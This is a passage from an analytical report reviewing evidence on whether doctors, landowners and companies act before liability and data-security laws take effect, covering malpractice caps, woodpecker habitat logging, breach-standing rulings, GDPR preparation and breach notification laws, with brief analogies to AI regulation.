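The study used yearly counts of doctors from 1980 to 2001 in the specialties that patients sue most often, such as obstetrics and several kinds of surgery. It compared each state that capped damages, from five years before the cap to four years after, with states that had no cap. These results are from the study's preferred version of the analysis.

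| How the model treats anticipation | Effect on the number of doctors after the cap | Effect one year before | Effect two years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.1% | Assumed to be zero | Assumed to be zero |
| Separate effect for each of four earlier years | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Fixed discounting, predicting from two years ahead | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Fixed discounting, predicting from three years ahead | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

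The estimated effect after adoption at least doubles under fixed discounting, and there is an early effect of 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before a cap. These estimates are fragile. The early effects in the second row are too small to distinguish from zero. When Malani and Reif predicted next year's number of doctors from past numbers instead of later ones, the effect after the cap fell to 0.3% and the early effect almost vanished. No two models differ significantly in their estimates of the effect after adoption. The highest estimate of θ, 0.735, also implies that doctors discount the future at 36% a year, which is in the upper range of other researchers' estimates.

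The preferred version includes a separate long-run trend for each state. Without those trends, the model that doesn't account for anticipation gives an effect of 3.4% to 7.1%. A trend can absorb a gradual early response along with other changes in the state. The small estimates may therefore leave out some anticipation, and the large ones may include growth that would have happened without the caps.

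### Whether the doctors caused the law

The usual objection to reading an early rise as anticipation is that the rise may have caused the law, or that something else caused both. For example, a state might have passed a cap because its growing medical profession had more political influence.

Malani and Reif reply first with historical evidence. Doctors' lobbies focused on other reforms, such as caps on non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering. Only about a quarter of the states that capped punitive damages limited the cap to medical cases. The second wave of caps, in the 1990s, followed the publicity over a woman who spilled hot McDonald's coffee on herself and initially won $2.7 million in punitive damages. Malani and Reif also excluded the states whose caps applied only to medical cases, since doctors were more likely to have influenced those caps.

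The direction of the early change also counts against the objection. States are usually thought to limit liability when they are losing doctors. The number of doctors did fall before states capped total damages, a reform always aimed at medicine, but it rose before they capped punitive damages. If business-friendly states simply attracted more doctors and were also more likely to adopt caps, their number of doctors should have kept growing faster after the cap, but the extra growth came only before it.

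Doctors could plausibly have known the caps were coming. Pennsylvania adopted its cap in January 1997, and Malani and Reif found 84 articles mentioning "tort reform" in its two largest local newspapers over the previous four years. They concede they have no clean test to distinguish anticipation from reverse causation. Their historical argument makes reverse causation less likely, but it doesn't rule out a third influence that peaked just before the caps.

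Fear of punitive damages is harder to accept as a motive, because courts award them in only 1% to 4% of malpractice trials. Malani and Reif answer that this national figure includes states that already cap or prohibit punitive damages, and that almost half the states forbid insurers to cover them, so doctors may have to pay them personally.

Caps on non-economic damages should matter more to most doctors than caps on punitive damages, but the evidence on their effects is mixed. Malani and Reif cite Klick and Stratmann, who found that caps on non-economic damages raised the number of doctors in high-risk specialties by 6% relative to low-risk ones. Paik, Black and Hyman later studied nine states that adopted these caps between 2002 and 2005 and found no increase in the number of doctors treating patients, overall or in rural areas. They had reached much the same conclusion in an earlier study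 of Texas with Silver. If doctors barely responded to these caps once they were law, it is less likely that many moved years ahead of a cap on punitive damages. Malani and Reif's estimates are better evidence of how much a study can miss by ignoring anticipation than of how many doctors moved early.

Doctors also have more reason than most firms to look far ahead. Moving an established practice is expensive, so most of the adjustment to a change in liability law comes from new doctors choosing where to practice and older ones deciding when to retire. Someone who opens a practice in 1995 may still be working under that state's law in 2015. Tarn can hire a security engineer within months, so it loses little by waiting. Rebuilding its databases is a longer commitment, more like a doctor's choice of state, so an early response would be easiest to find there.

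A comparison between states can miss anticipation when doctors in both states expect the law. Malani and Reif note that if doctors in two states think a cap on damages equally likely and only one state passes it, there will be no gap between the states in the years before the cap.

### Acting early to escape a rule

In the examples so far, people acted early by moving towards what the law would bring about, but they may also use the time to put themselves beyond its reach. According to the original study of landowners who cleared forest, they were trying to act before red-cockaded woodpeckers arrived. The case is sometimes described as a rush to finish before the Endangered Species Act came into force, and Malani and Reif describe the landowners as killing endangered species ahead of a law. But the Act dates from 1973, and the woodpecker had been on the federal list of endangered species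 since 1970.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, explain why landowners have an incentive to log early. Owners may not damage the habitat of an endangered species living on their land, but they can legally log suitable habitat before the species arrives. Red-cockaded woodpeckers prefer to nest in pines more than 70 years old, and they fly up to 15 miles to find new habitat or a mate. Under the federal guidelines of 1985, a private owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, which researchers estimated cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. An owner could avoid both the requirement and the cost by cutting the trees before they were old enough to attract the birds.

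In Lueck and Michael's model, the owner logs early if

γδ(B − A) > C,

where γ is the chance that woodpeckers move in, δ the chance that officials detect them, B the value of the timber, A what the land could earn if logging were banned, and C the cost of cutting too soon. Suppose the timber is worth $100,000, the land could earn $20,000 from quail hunting and the sale of pine needles for mulch, and cutting early costs $8,000. The owner then logs early once the combined chance of arrival and detection passes 10%. This is the same kind of threshold that determined when Tarn should prepare for a mandate, except that here passing it harms the public.

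Lueck and Michael tested the model on 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, which government foresters surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners logged 385 of them between the surveys. Lueck and Michael measured risk by the number of known woodpecker colonies near each plot. For a 50-year-old stand of trees, the estimated chance of logging over the period was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies, the average in the area where the birds were most common. Going from 7 colonies to 171 also lowered the age at which owners cut their trees by an average of 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael think it more plausible that a few owners changed their plans a great deal than that every owner cut slightly early. The average would fall by three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70.

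Early logging removed an estimated 4,125 to 13,318 acres of habitat in the Sandhills, the region with the most birds. Under ideal conditions, that habitat could have supported 21 to 67 colonies. Private land there held only 84 in the early 1980s.

The statistical support is moderate. The results for colonies within 10 and 15 miles are significant at the 5% level, but only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction. The result for colonies within five miles is not significant. Lueck and Michael suggest that restrictions may already have stopped some owners this close to the birds from logging. The plots with many colonies nearby are also concentrated in a few counties, so some other feature of those counties could explain part of the difference.

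Lueck and Michael also mention that in the spring of 1999, after North Carolina officials proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months. This comes from a newspaper report and has no comparison group, but the size and speed of the change make explanations other than the proposed limits less likely.

Lueck and Michael (2004) again found early logging in data from the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. By then, owners with woodpeckers on their land faced fewer restrictions. In 1992 the Fish and Wildlife Service drafted guidance that roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect for each colony. In 1995 it started a Safe Harbor programme, under which an owner who protected an agreed number of birds faced no further restrictions if more arrived. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that owners did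 less early logging because they had less to fear.

A rule on AI could create a similar incentive if it applied only to models above a certain size or released after a certain date. A company might release a model before that date or build one just below the size limit, and an outsider who looked only at the models the rule covered would miss both changes.

### Who may sue after a data breach

In data security, liability has changed partly through the courts. To have standing to sue in an American federal court, a person must show an actual or imminent injury. After a breach, many customers know only that a thief has their details and may use them one day. If courts don't count that risk as an injury, the company can expect to lose little from lawsuits.

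Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether customers can sue over the threat of future harm from exposed data, and each court's rulings bind only the area it covers. In *Katz v. Pershing* (2012), the court for part of New England held that a customer of a financial company could not sue over a mere threat of future harm. Katz's case was weak because she had not identified any occasion on which an outsider had seen her data. In *Attias v. CareFirst* (2017), the court in Washington, D.C. took a broader view and revived a lawsuit over a 2014 attack on the health insurer CareFirst (Bronstad, 2017, *D.C. Circuit Reverses Dismissal of Case over Cyberattack*). Under that ruling, customers can sue if a thief has taken sensitive information, particularly if it plausibly includes their Social Security and credit card numbers.

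*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) lists the main rulings on whether victims of data breaches can sue. Most of the appeals courts on the list had let victims sue by 2018, some because the victims had already lost time or money and others because the theft itself put them at risk. In 2010 the appeals court covering the west coast accepted a claim from Starbucks employees whose data were on a stolen laptop. In 2015 another court revived a case against the retailer Neiman Marcus, from which hackers had taken the card details of as many as 350,000 customers. Fortune (2015) reported that a legal rule had until then shielded companies from damages.

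A ruling like *Attias* is a liability shock and should raise security spending, though perhaps not by much. Customers who can sue won't necessarily win large sums, and in the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, doubling the company's loss raised its best level of spending by only a third.

No study appears to measure whether companies spent more on security, or suffered fewer breaches, after these rulings. A difference-in-differences comparison of regions with different law would be difficult because a national retailer has customers in all of them, and a favourable court in one region protects it only there. By 2017 a company's lawyers could also see from rulings elsewhere which way the courts were moving. If a company spent more after the Neiman Marcus decision in 2015, a comparison that started with *Attias* would miss part of its response.

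The closest thing to a measurement comes from a narrower right in some state breach notification laws, which lets people sue a company that is late in telling them about a breach. Vaaler and Greenwood compared states with and without this right from 2005 to 2019 and found no significant change in the number of breaches or of records exposed. They describe their null results as precise, but the estimate for this group of laws is very uncertain. It is about 12% more breaches, with a margin of error that runs from roughly 40% fewer to more than twice as many. A right to sue over late notice is also a weaker threat than a right to sue over poor security.

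### Fines with two years' notice

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, seems to have given companies a better chance to prepare in advance. It requires organisations to protect personal data with appropriate security measures, and regulators can fine those that break its rules up to €20 million or 4% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and it applied from May 2018, so companies had two years in which they knew its requirements, its start date and the maximum fine.

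Many companies were slow to prepare for the GDPR. For its *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2018* (2018), Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport commissioned interviews with 1,519 businesses between October and December 2017, five to seven months before the GDPR applied. Only 38% had heard of it. Of those, 27% had changed how they operated because of it, and 49% of the businesses that had made changes said that some of the changes concerned cyber security. Together, these shares imply that about 5% of all businesses had made cyber security changes because of the GDPR.

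| Size of business | Had heard of the GDPR | Had made changes, among those aware | Had made changes, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38% | 27% | 10% |
| Medium (50 to 249 employees) | 66% | 48% | 32% |
| Large (250 or more) | 80% | 55% | 44% |

The last column multiplies the first two figures in each row and covers changes of any kind, not only to security. Large companies and financial firms were far more likely to have acted. Among financial firms, 79% had heard of the law, and 54% of those had made changes. Malani and Reif's conditions for anticipation help explain the difference, since most small businesses did not meet the basic condition of knowing about the rule. A frontier AI company has its own lawyers and lobbyists, unlike a small shop that has never heard of a new law, so the figures for large companies are the better guide to AI.

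Many more businesses reported changes later. In the following year's survey, according to Wired-Gov's *DCMS Releases Cyber Breaches Survey 2019* (2019), 30% of businesses said they had changed their security policies or processes because of the GDPR, and in interviews at the end of 2019 the figure was 38%. The questions differed somewhat from year to year. No survey covers the last few months before May 2018, when many companies were probably busiest, so the rise from 5% to 30% includes both late preparation and changes made after the law applied. Still, most of the businesses that eventually made changes had not done so when three quarters of the notice period had passed.

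A global survey of 1,300 executives in 2017 gives a more favourable picture of organisations that prepared for the GDPR. The consultancy RSM summarises the results in *Impact of the GDPR on Cyber Security Outcomes* (2020), a report for the British government. Among organisations that already complied with the GDPR or had a plan to, 56% had hired testers to try to break into their systems, against 17% of those without a plan. The prepared organisations were also more than one and a half times as likely to report higher spending on managing cyber risk. Organisations that take security seriously may simply be the ones that plan for new laws, and the researchers concluded that good risk management was both a cause and a consequence of compliance.

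Executives seem to have overestimated how ready they would be for the GDPR. RSM cites a Capgemini survey in which 78% had expected their organisations to comply by the time it applied, but only 28% reported that they did.

RSM also ran its own surveys of staff and board members, which drew 1,233 responses. The results suggest that the GDPR had some effect, since 82% of respondents attributed the changes in their security over the previous three years to it "at least to a small extent", though only 23% called it the most important factor. Some of the extra effort may have been misdirected. More than a third thought the GDPR had drawn too much attention to data protection at the expense of other parts of security, and 27% said it had led to excessive investment.

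These are all people's own accounts of why their organisations changed. Companies were also reacting to frequent news of cyber attacks at the time, and the surveys do not compare businesses under the GDPR with similar ones outside it, so they can't show how much security would have improved without the law. They do show that a fixed date and a large maximum fine were not enough to make most businesses start early.

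### Shields for companies with good security

Some American states have offered companies protection from lawsuits in return for good security. Ohio was the first, with the Ohio Data Protection Act, which was signed on 3 August 2018 and came into force on 2 November. Under the Act, a company gains a defence against certain lawsuits over a breach if it can prove that its cybersecurity programme met recognised industry standards, according to the law firm Jones Day (2018). Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) stresses that compliance is entirely voluntary. Utah and Connecticut have passed similar laws, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024) groups with Ohio's as "safe harbor" laws.

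The incentive can be large enough to change a company's decision. Suppose a recognised programme would cost Tarn $2 million a year more than it saves in avoided disruption, and lawsuits over breaches cost Tarn an average of $3 million a year. If the programme prevents a third of those breaches, it saves $1 million a year in lawsuits, so Tarn turns it down. Tarn would adopt the programme if it also provided a complete defence in court, because it would then save the full $3 million.

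The shield is worth less where victims find it hard to sue. If courts dismissed most claims and Tarn's lawsuits cost only $1 million a year, even a complete defence would not cover the $2 million. Rulings that make it easier to sue therefore make a safe-harbour law more attractive to companies. Ohio passed its law two years after the federal appeals court that covers the state let victims sue the insurer Nationwide over stolen data.

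Critics object that victims pay for the incentive. The consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse argues in *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* that the law lets companies avoid compensating victims if they take certain security steps, and that it encourages a race to the bottom. Part of this follows from Tarn's figures. Once Tarn meets the standard, lawsuits no longer cost it anything, so it gains less from any further protection. A company that already did more than the standard required might cut back. The result depends on how demanding the standard is and how quickly it is updated. The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, defends binding security rules in *Cybersecurity* on the grounds that companies leave the effects on everyone else out of their investment decisions. A shield from lawsuits removes one of the pressures on companies to take those effects into account.

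There appears to be no study of whether Ohio's law raised security spending or reduced breaches. The timing of companies' security programmes would also be hard to interpret, because the law sets no deadline for adopting one. A company only needs to have a programme in place before a breach that leads to a lawsuit. A company that adopted one in 2021, after the law took effect, would still have been in time for any later breach.

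## Evidence from breach notification laws

Breach notification laws also let a company choose its own level of security, but they make a breach more expensive and embarrassing because the company must announce it. A company that spends more on security because of such a law is trying to avoid a future announcement, so it behaves more like a company facing a liability shock than one following a security rule. Unlike the GDPR surveys, the main studies of these laws don't rely on companies' own accounts of why they changed.

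### How the laws work and how they spread

The governor of California signed the first breach notification law on 25 September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. While the bill was before the legislature, hackers broke into a state data centre that held information on officials, including legislators. The centre's managers waited two months to tell the officials. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) reports that the bill then passed quickly, with no votes against it. Companies had little warning before the law was signed, but they had nine months to prepare before it took effect.

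California's breach notification law applies to any business operating in the state, wherever its headquarters are, that holds computerised personal data on residents, such as a name together with a Social Security or bank account number. If an unauthorised person acquires unencrypted data, the business must tell the residents "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". Customers can sue a business that hides a breach. Other states used the law as a template, and almost all of them, counting the District of Columbia as a state, passed their own within a few years, according to the effective dates that Murciano-Goroff lists.

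| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laws in force | 1 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 11 | 29 | 38 | 42 | 46 | 47 | 51 |

Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* describes two purposes for these laws. They let people protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports to stop others borrowing in their names, and they give companies an incentive to secure data, since they would have to announce a breach. Some states also require companies to notify the state's attorney general or the credit reporting agencies, some set a deadline of 45, 60 or 90 days, and some let customers sue. Most states excuse a company from giving notice if it concludes that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. Most also excuse the loss of encrypted data, which rewards companies for encrypting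 their records before a breach.

### What companies changed

Murciano-Goroff measured the age of the software that runs companies' websites, a measure that companies can't easily exaggerate. A web server, the program that sends a site's pages to visitors, usually includes its name and version in its replies. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of websites, kept these replies. Murciano-Goroff matched them to 213,810 American companies with more than 50 employees, month by month from 2000 to 2018, and counted the months since the release of the version each company was using. Developers often release new versions to close security holes, so old software suggests neglect. Updating Apache, the most widely used server at the time, was free of licence fees, but it took staff time, could put a site offline and sometimes meant rewriting pages.

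California's law also covered companies in other states that sold to Californians, so those companies couldn't serve as a comparison group. Murciano-Goroff therefore kept only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, and excluded the states bordering California. The main analysis also covers only Apache users, because Apache announces its exact version. These limits reduced the sample from 213,810 companies to about 14,000 to 15,000, and the study compared the change in California with the change elsewhere. Some companies hid their version number, and Murciano-Goroff treated them in three ways.

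| Treatment of companies that hid their version | Average age of software | Change after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 19.4 months | 0.33 months newer (1.7%) |
| Assumed to run the newest version | 17.8 months | 0.49 months newer (2.7%) |
| Assumed to run software of average age | 19.4 months | 0.36 months newer (1.9%) |

The software was 10 to 15 days newer. Murciano-Goroff also estimated how the age of a site's software relates to its chance of being hacked, using data from 2005 to 2018 on about 172,600 sites, 423 of which were hacked. Software that was 10% older was associated with about 1.6% higher odds of being hacked. If older software were the cause, the change in California would have cut the odds of being hacked by less than half a percent. The newer software may matter more as a sign that companies were taking more care in general, but the study didn't measure anything else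 they did.

Murciano-Goroff reports a stronger response among companies with more than 250 employees, whose software became 1.3 to 1.6 months newer, or about 7% to 9%. These figures conflict with the ones in the table. In the same regressions, smaller companies' software became 0.49 to 0.63 months newer. In each version, both large and small companies gained more than companies as a whole, which is impossible. The numbers would be consistent if the extra effect of size had the opposite sign and large companies made up about 15% of the Californian sample. Large companies' software would then have become 0.3 to 0.6 months older. The published figures aren't enough to tell which reading is correct, so the claim that large companies responded more is unreliable.

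The overall effect is fragile as well. Only one state had a law, so anything else that affected Californian companies at the time could be mistaken for an effect of the law. As a check, Murciano-Goroff built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble California before the law. The average effect was 0.25 months, which isn't distinguishable from zero, and the monthly estimates ranged from 1.2 months newer to 1.4 months older. Among 13,929 companies using Microsoft's server, the change was 0.11 months, also indistinguishable from zero. This test is weak because Microsoft's server reports only its major version, which doesn't show whether a company installed smaller security updates.

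In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with breach notification laws. According to Murciano-Goroff's summary, the increase came where the law excused the loss of encrypted data. Hospitals in those states could avoid the duty to notify by encrypting, so a cost-conscious hospital would be expected to encrypt more. Encryption limits the harm when data go missing but does little to keep intruders out, so a hospital could meet the exemption without improving its other defences.

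*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024), published in *MIS Quarterly*, applies difference-in-differences to the staggered state laws. It finds that companies under a law were more likely than others to make two kinds of safety investment: appointing executives who specialise in information technology and repairing weaknesses in their internal controls over computer systems. Only listed companies routinely report such weaknesses, so the finding probably describes fairly large firms. The repairs may also have been partly a response to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which overhauled financial reporting by listed companies in 2002, just before most of the state laws. That Act applied in every state, so it would distort the comparison only if companies in early-adopting states reacted to it differently.

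### Whether breaches became rarer

If companies invested more, they should have had fewer breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports that breaches fell significantly after the laws took effect, both those that began inside a company and attacks from outside. They fell more at companies that depended more on sensitive customer data or operated where privacy protection was stricter.

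In *Fool Me Twice?*, Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019) followed 4,622 organisations from their first recorded breach until 2016, and compared the number of later breaches before and after changes in their state's law. When a state let customers sue, the expected number of further breaches per organisation halved, from 0.108 to 0.054 a year. None of the other four features of the laws they examined, such as notifying the attorney general or excusing the loss of encrypted data, had a significant effect in the main analysis.

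The estimate that further breaches fall by half depends on a baseline of 0.108, the regression's prediction for an organisation in a state with none of the five features. The organisations actually averaged 0.036 further breaches a year, which is less than the estimated fall. When Buckman and colleagues allowed for a steady trend over time, the fall shrank to 0.039. The result does suggest that lawsuits matter more to a company than the duty to notify, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

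Vaaler and Greenwood counted the breaches recorded in each state in each year from 2005 to 2019 and found no detectable fall after a breach notification law took effect. The number of breaches was about 4% lower, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 21% higher. The number of records exposed was about 16% higher, with a margin from 70% fewer to more than four times as many. The results were much the same when they looked separately at hackers and employee errors, at companies outside the 500 largest listed ones, and at the years up to 2010. Some states also passed laws that regulated companies' data security directly, and those had no detectable effect either.

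Vaaler and Greenwood call these null results precise because they count any effect smaller than 36% of a standard deviation as no meaningful difference. The number of records varies so much from state to state that even a fall of about 80% would count as no meaningful difference. The null result for the number of breaches is more informative because it makes a fall of a third or more unlikely, but it is still compatible with a fall of a fifth.

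#### Why the studies disagree

Buckman and colleagues used the same source as Vaaler and Greenwood, a list of breaches that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has kept since 2005. Vaaler and Greenwood added up every recorded breach in a state, including those at government agencies, so their total could hide an improvement among companies with sensitive data. Buckman and colleagues followed only organisations that had already suffered a breach, which may have had the most to fix and the most to fear from a lawsuit. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* compared individual companies and found that the effect varied among them.

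All these comparisons have the same legal problem. A breach notification law protects a state's residents, wherever the company that lost their data has its headquarters. A national retailer based in Ohio had to notify its Californian customers from 2003, so it had much less reason to change its practices when Ohio's own law took effect in 2006. A study that assigns each company to one state will therefore tend to underestimate the laws' combined effect.

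The Clearinghouse list begins two years after California's law, so it has no data from before that law and at most part of a year of data from before each of the ten laws of 2005. Vaaler and Greenwood acknowledge that this may understate the effect of the earliest laws. They can estimate the effect only from states that acted later, when many companies already had customers covered by another state's law.

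Vaaler and Greenwood's results also depend on which states they compare. About 85% of the weight in their estimate for exposed records came from comparisons with states that already had a law, and those comparisons showed increases. The other 15% came from comparing states that had just adopted a law with states that had not yet done so, and there the number of records fell by almost 80%. The overall null result averages these opposite effects. The large fall is based on few state-years and may be chance. They also ran a newer method that corrects the weighting and found no drop, so the breakdown weakens their conclusion but does not overturn it.

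The dates may also be a problem. Vaaler and Greenwood list Florida's law under 2014, and Connecticut's and Vermont's under 2012. Murciano-Goroff lists laws in force in Florida from 2005, Connecticut from 2006 and Vermont from 2007. States often amend these laws, so the later years may refer to revised versions. If the regressions use the later years, they treat some companies as not covered by any law for up to nine years after one took effect, which would make the laws' effect look smaller.

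The most serious difficulty is that the laws change which breaches become public. Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year, and 40 become public. The state passes a law, companies improve their security, and the true number falls to 80. But the law also makes half of the breaches public, so the recorded number is still 40. Vaaler and Greenwood cite a study by Nieuwesteeg that found more recorded notifications after these laws, although companies still reported only a small share of their breaches. Fourteen states also began publishing breach notices between 2007 and 2018, which made it easier for the Clearinghouse to find them.

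Vaaler and Greenwood tested whether differences in reporting affected their result by looking only at health care breaches, which mostly reach the list through the federal health department, and then by excluding breaches that came from state attorneys general. Neither changed the result. These checks address how breaches reach the list, but not whether companies conceal them. More honest reporting would hide a real fall in breaches, so it can't explain why *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found one. In the study of repeat breaches, however, concealment could create a false fall, because a company that customers can sue has a stronger motive to hide a second breach. Buckman and colleagues accept that companies may have hidden some. On balance, this evidence favours a modest fall in breaches at companies with a lot of sensitive data, and no large fall across the economy.

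### Identity theft

Identity theft is a less direct measure of a company's security spending, but victims report it to the authorities themselves, so the figures don't depend on companies admitting to breaches. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) found in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* that the laws reduced it by an average of 6.1%. Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the analysis with reports to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and found a fall of about 5% for 2005 to 2010. When they extended the period to 2019, the fall shrank to about 3%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

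Kesari studied each feature of the laws separately, using FTC reports since 2000 to compare each state that adopted the feature with a weighted mix of states that had not.

| Feature of the law | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| First breach notification law | −5.6% |
| Company must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Company must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
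| Fixed deadline for telling customers | −9.3% |
| Company must disclose lost encrypted data if the key is lost too | −11.5% |
| Customers can sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches that the company judges harmless | +4.9% |

These figures are a poor guide to how much companies invest in security. Identity theft can fall because companies lose less data, because customers react faster after a loss, or because a regulator steps in. Kesari finds that the largest effects come from provisions that help people limit the damage, and that relying on a company's fear of embarrassment may be counterproductive. The encryption result is the best evidence here for better security, since a company that must disclose a loss of encrypted data when the key is also lost has a reason to store the key separately. Even so, the number of reports may change when the number of thefts does not. People who receive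 a letter about a breach may check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which might explain the increase in the last row. Kesari considers this possibility but thinks the evidence for it is weak.

The later results may differ from the early ones because criminals became more sophisticated in the 2010s and markets for stolen identities grew. Alternatively, the laws may have produced a one-time improvement in care that faded as letters about breaches became routine. Neither set of results shows which explanation is right.

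### What a disclosed breach costs a company

Notification laws can encourage investment in security only if disclosure hurts the company. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers punish a company that announces a breach. They studied Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain. Hackers stole 56 million card numbers from it over several months in 2014 before the journalist Brian Krebs revealed the breach on 2 September.

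Hydari and colleagues studied the debit card transactions that one large bank processed at 302 Home Depot stores in five states, covering the nine weeks before the news of the breach and eleven weeks starting with the week it broke. The breach affected every store, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so they compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, a rival chain, within three miles with the 114 that did not. Angry customers near a Lowe's could easily switch, while those without a nearby alternative would probably keep coming. If customers punished Home Depot for the breach, sales should therefore have fallen at the first group of stores relative to the second.

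The estimated effect on Home Depot's sales was zero, with a margin of error of about 18% either way. Visits rose by an estimated 1%, with a margin of about 6%. These results make a mass switch to Lowe's unlikely. Home Depot could still have lost business, because the comparison between two groups of its stores would not detect an equal fall across the chain. For example, customers who put off a new kitchen or drove five miles to a Lowe's could have reduced sales in both groups.

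Other evidence suggests that customers and investors react briefly. Hydari and colleagues cite research by Janakiraman and colleagues on a breach that affected only one of a retailer's sales channels. Customers of that channel spent less there, but many moved to the retailer's other channels, and the effect wore off. Kesari cites a study by Goel and Shawky in which share prices dipped slightly after a breach announcement and quickly recovered.

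Direct costs are larger. Buckman and colleagues cite estimates that a first breach costs a company $4 million on average and a later one nearly $10 million, and that breaches at the retailers Home Depot and Target cost the two companies more than $550 million in total. Regulators can add to these costs, as in 2018, when a group of states reached a $148 million settlement with Uber over a data breach. These costs are small for a company the size of Home Depot, which had about $83 billion in revenue in the year of its breach. When Home Depot announced the breach, it warned investors of lawsuits and repair costs but didn't mention lost customers.

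In the Gordon–Loeb model, a notification law raises security spending by raising the company's loss from a breach. If customers barely react, the law adds only the cost of letters, lawyers and fines, and the best level of spending rises only slightly. That would fit the 10 to 15 days of newer software in California. Hydari and colleagues go further and suggest that the laws may be ineffective, because they are supposed to work mainly through lost revenue. A single breach at one dominant chain can't establish this. Executives may fear for their own jobs even when sales hold up, and companies with less loyal customers may have more to lose. Target's breach did lead it to become one of the first American companies to accept the more secure chip cards. But Target had already been embarrassed by then, so this doesn't show whether the prospect of embarrassment is enough to make a company invest.

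### Whether these studies could see early action

Murciano-Goroff's study has monthly data and a nine-month gap between the law's signing and the date it took effect, so it should be the best of these studies for detecting whether companies prepared early. However, the main regression only compares average software age before and after the law, and it isn't clear which date divides the two periods. The paper uses "enacted" both for the governor's signing in September 2002 and for the law taking effect in July 2003. The main regression probably uses 1 July 2003, since an appendix gives that as the date of California's law and the synthetic control uses it too.

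The data before the signing are also thin. In July 2002 the discovery of a security hole in Apache made many companies update at once. Murciano-Goroff excludes that event by starting the analysis after it, which leaves only August and September 2002 before the governor signed the law.

Suppose Californian companies made their software a full month newer as soon as the governor signed the law, and kept it that way. If the regression starts the law in July 2003, the "before" period has 11 months, and companies had already reacted in nine of them. The average gain in that period is 9/11 of a month, or 0.82 months, so the measured effect of the law is only 0.18 months. If the regression starts the law at the signing, the measured effect is the full month, but it doesn't show whether the change came in the first week or a year later. According to the notes to the study's tables, the data begin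 in 2000, which conflicts with the text. The "before" period up to July 2003 would then have 42 months and the measured effect would be 0.79 months, but the period would also include the rush to repair Apache in July 2002.

The result of 0.33 to 0.49 months could therefore be most of the law's effect or a small part of it. Murciano-Goroff charts average software age in California and elsewhere, and judges the two trends to be very similar before the law. But the chart covers ages from 10 to 25 months, so a gap of a third of a month would be almost invisible. Estimating the gap separately for each month after the signing would be a more direct test, though it might still miss a small early response, because the synthetic control's monthly estimates of software age vary by more than a month for no evident reason.

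Vaaler and Greenwood dated each law from the year it took effect and estimated separate effects for earlier years. They found no consistent pattern in the number of breaches two, three and four years before a law. However, their baseline was the year of the law and the year before it. If companies improved their security in the final year before a law bound them, that improvement is part of the baseline, and the following years look unchanged. Preparation is most likely in that final year, because companies rarely hire engineers to meet a duty that is four years off.

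Kesari also uses effective dates, and the method tends to remove early effects. It weights other states so that their combined identity theft reports match the adopting state's in the years before the law. If companies had started to protect data a year early and reports had fallen, the weighted mix would tend to be one where reports had fallen too, and the early effect would become part of the comparison. For two features of the laws, notice to credit agencies and the lack of an exemption for harmless breaches, the match is worse in the last period before the law. An early response would look like this, but with so few years of data it could easily be chance.

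Buckman and colleagues' data include an organisation only after its first recorded breach, so the researchers can't see preparation by companies that had never been breached. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* measures the change in breaches after a law takes effect. A company that appointed a technology executive between a law's signing and its effective date would therefore count as having acted before the law, which would reduce the estimated effect. Miller and Tucker used the state laws to predict which hospitals would encrypt their data, in order to find out whether encryption prevents breaches, so they did not study when hospitals decided to encrypt.

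Breach notification laws spread quickly, which makes early action by companies both more likely and harder to detect. By the end of 2006, 29 of the 51 jurisdictions had a law, so companies in the other 22 had good reason to expect one soon. Any early improvements they made would have shrunk the difference researchers were measuring between jurisdictions with and without a law.

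## Evidence from disclosure rules and surveys of security managers

Breach notification laws require a company to report only after it has lost data. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also required companies listed on American stock exchanges to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. It issued its first guidance twelve years before that rule, so these companies had much more warning than Californian companies had of the first notification law.

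### From guidance to a rule

*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) describes the main steps. Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* gives the month of the proposal.

| Date | Step | What it meant for companies |
|---|---|---|
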